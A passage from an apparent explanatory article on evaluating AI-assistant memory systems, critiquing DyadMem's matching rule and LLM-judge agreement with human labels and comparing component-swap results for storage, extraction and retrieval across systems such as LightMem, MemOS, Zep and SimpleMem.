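Models score lowest on events, with an average F1 of 16%, compared with about 25% for facts and about 50% for the assistant's role and working methods. The overall average is therefore low partly because of what the annotators chose to record. But not all events are trivial. One sample question, about what two sentences suggested by the assistant have in common, can't be answered without the entries that record them. Even 50% is poor for explicit instructions such as "lead with the answer".

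The matching rule may also reject good entries. A program first scores how similar two entries are in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. It accepts pairs that score 0.82 or above and rejects those below 0.67. For pairs in between, a second model checks whether each entry implies the other. Suppose the reference contains "Maria closed her old card" and "Maria opened a new card", but the assistant stores "Maria closed her old card and opened a new one" as a single entry. The combined entry implies both reference entries, but neither of them implies it. If its similarity to each falls in the middle range, the assistant gets no credit for a good record.

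The opposite error is also possible. Two entries that differ in one digit of a card number may be similar enough to pass without the second check. It isn't obvious which error is more common.

The paper's comparison with human labels doesn't settle this, because it covers only the judge of the final answers. People labelled 5,935 answers, and GPT-5-mini's labels matched theirs on 86.5%, with a κ of 0.71.

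| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini: correct | 1,779 | 403 |
| GPT-5-mini: wrong | 397 | 3,356 |

The judge rejected 18% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 11% of those that people rejected. Tao and colleagues describe these rates as nearly symmetric, but only the numbers of errors are nearly equal. The two kinds of error cancel out in this sample, where about 37% of the answers were correct, but they wouldn't for a model that is right much more often.

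The exact scores also depend on the judge. On a sample of 300 histories, Kimi-K3 scored 74.9% when GPT-5-mini was the judge and about 63% with each of two other judges. The rankings are much more reliable than the percentages, because the order of the models hardly changed between judges and no model moved by more than three places.

Capture scoring could be calibrated in a similar way, by having people compare a few hundred reference memories that the program marked as missing with everything the model stored from that session. It would also help to calculate capture recall only for the memories that some question needs, which DyadMem already labels. If Kimi-K3's recall rose from 18.6% to 70% on those memories, the low score would mostly reflect memories that the questions never use. If it stayed near 20%, errors in the matching would be the first explanation to check.

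### Changing one component at a time

Gold substitution measures how far a component is from perfect, but a developer choosing between two real components needs to swap one for the other, as BrowseComp-Plus does with retrievers. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, June 2026) compared 12 complete memory systems on 11 datasets, then swapped individual components. Two of the researchers work for MemTensor and co-wrote the paper on MemOS, one of the systems tested.

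They divide memory into storage, extraction, retrieval and maintenance, which roughly correspond to DyadMem's first three stages. The table shows some of their swaps. The first score is the F1 overlap between the system's answers and the reference answers on LoCoMo. The second is the share of LongMemEval answers that contain the exact reference answer.

| Component | System and change | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
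|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | LightMem: user's own words → summaries | 38.9 → 15.6 | 26.0 → 11.7 |
| Storage | LightMem: user's own words → compressed text | 38.9 → 38.6 | 26.0 → 10.7 |
| Extraction | MemOS: fast → detailed | 40.8 → 5.0 | 20.7 → 22.3 |
| Retrieval | SimpleMem: direct search → planned search | 18.7 → 20.7 | 17.0 → 21.7 |
| Retrieval | A-MEM: balanced → more weight on keywords | 24.6 → 23.0 | 27.5 → 24.3 |

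Keeping the original words worked best, which fits DyadMem's finding that models store too little. The second row also shows that testing on one dataset isn't enough, because compression barely lowered the LoCoMo score but cut the LongMemEval score by more than half. MemOS's detailed extraction was slightly better on LongMemEval but nearly useless on LoCoMo. The drop from 40.8 to 5.0 looks more like a malfunction or a mismatch with the test than an ordinary effect of detailed extraction, so generalizing from it would be unwise.

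In the maintenance stage, stricter merging of related memories raised MemoryOS's LoCoMo score only from 23.2 to 23.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Waiting longer before moving new memories into the long-term store lowered the score to 20.6.

In the retrieval experiments, recall and answer quality rose or fell together within each system. Planning raised SimpleMem's recall from 86.4% to 90.6%, and its answers improved. Shifting A-MEM towards keywords lowered its recall from 49.9% to 44.3%, and its answers got worse. But A-MEM had much lower recall than SimpleMem and still gave better answers on both datasets. The recall figures may not be strictly comparable, because the systems store and return different kinds of entry. As with Kimi-K3 and Gemini, a component score can be useful for improving one system but unreliable for choosing between systems.

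Zhou and colleagues also found that no system was best at everything. On LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, Zep, which stores facts as a network with dates, did best. 44.4% of its answers contained the right text, compared with 15.6% for Mem0 and 6.7% for SimpleMem. On questions about the order and timing of events, Cognee came first and Zep fell to 13.3%. Zep and Cognee were also slow, taking about 155 and 117 seconds per question, including the time to build the memory. LightMem took under 4 seconds, but its answers were less accurate.

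*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) found that retrieval matters more than storage, although the table might suggest the opposite. The study tested all nine combinations of three ways of writing memories and three ways of retrieving them on LoCoMo. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across retrieval methods, while the writing method made a difference of only 3 to 8 points.

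The two results don't necessarily conflict. A swap measures only the difference between the options tested, so including one very bad summarizer makes storage look important, and including a weak search method does the same for retrieval. In both studies, storing the original text worked at least as well as more elaborate methods. For the refund assistant, the shop could therefore start by keeping Maria's messages as she wrote them, then compare search methods on its own conversations.
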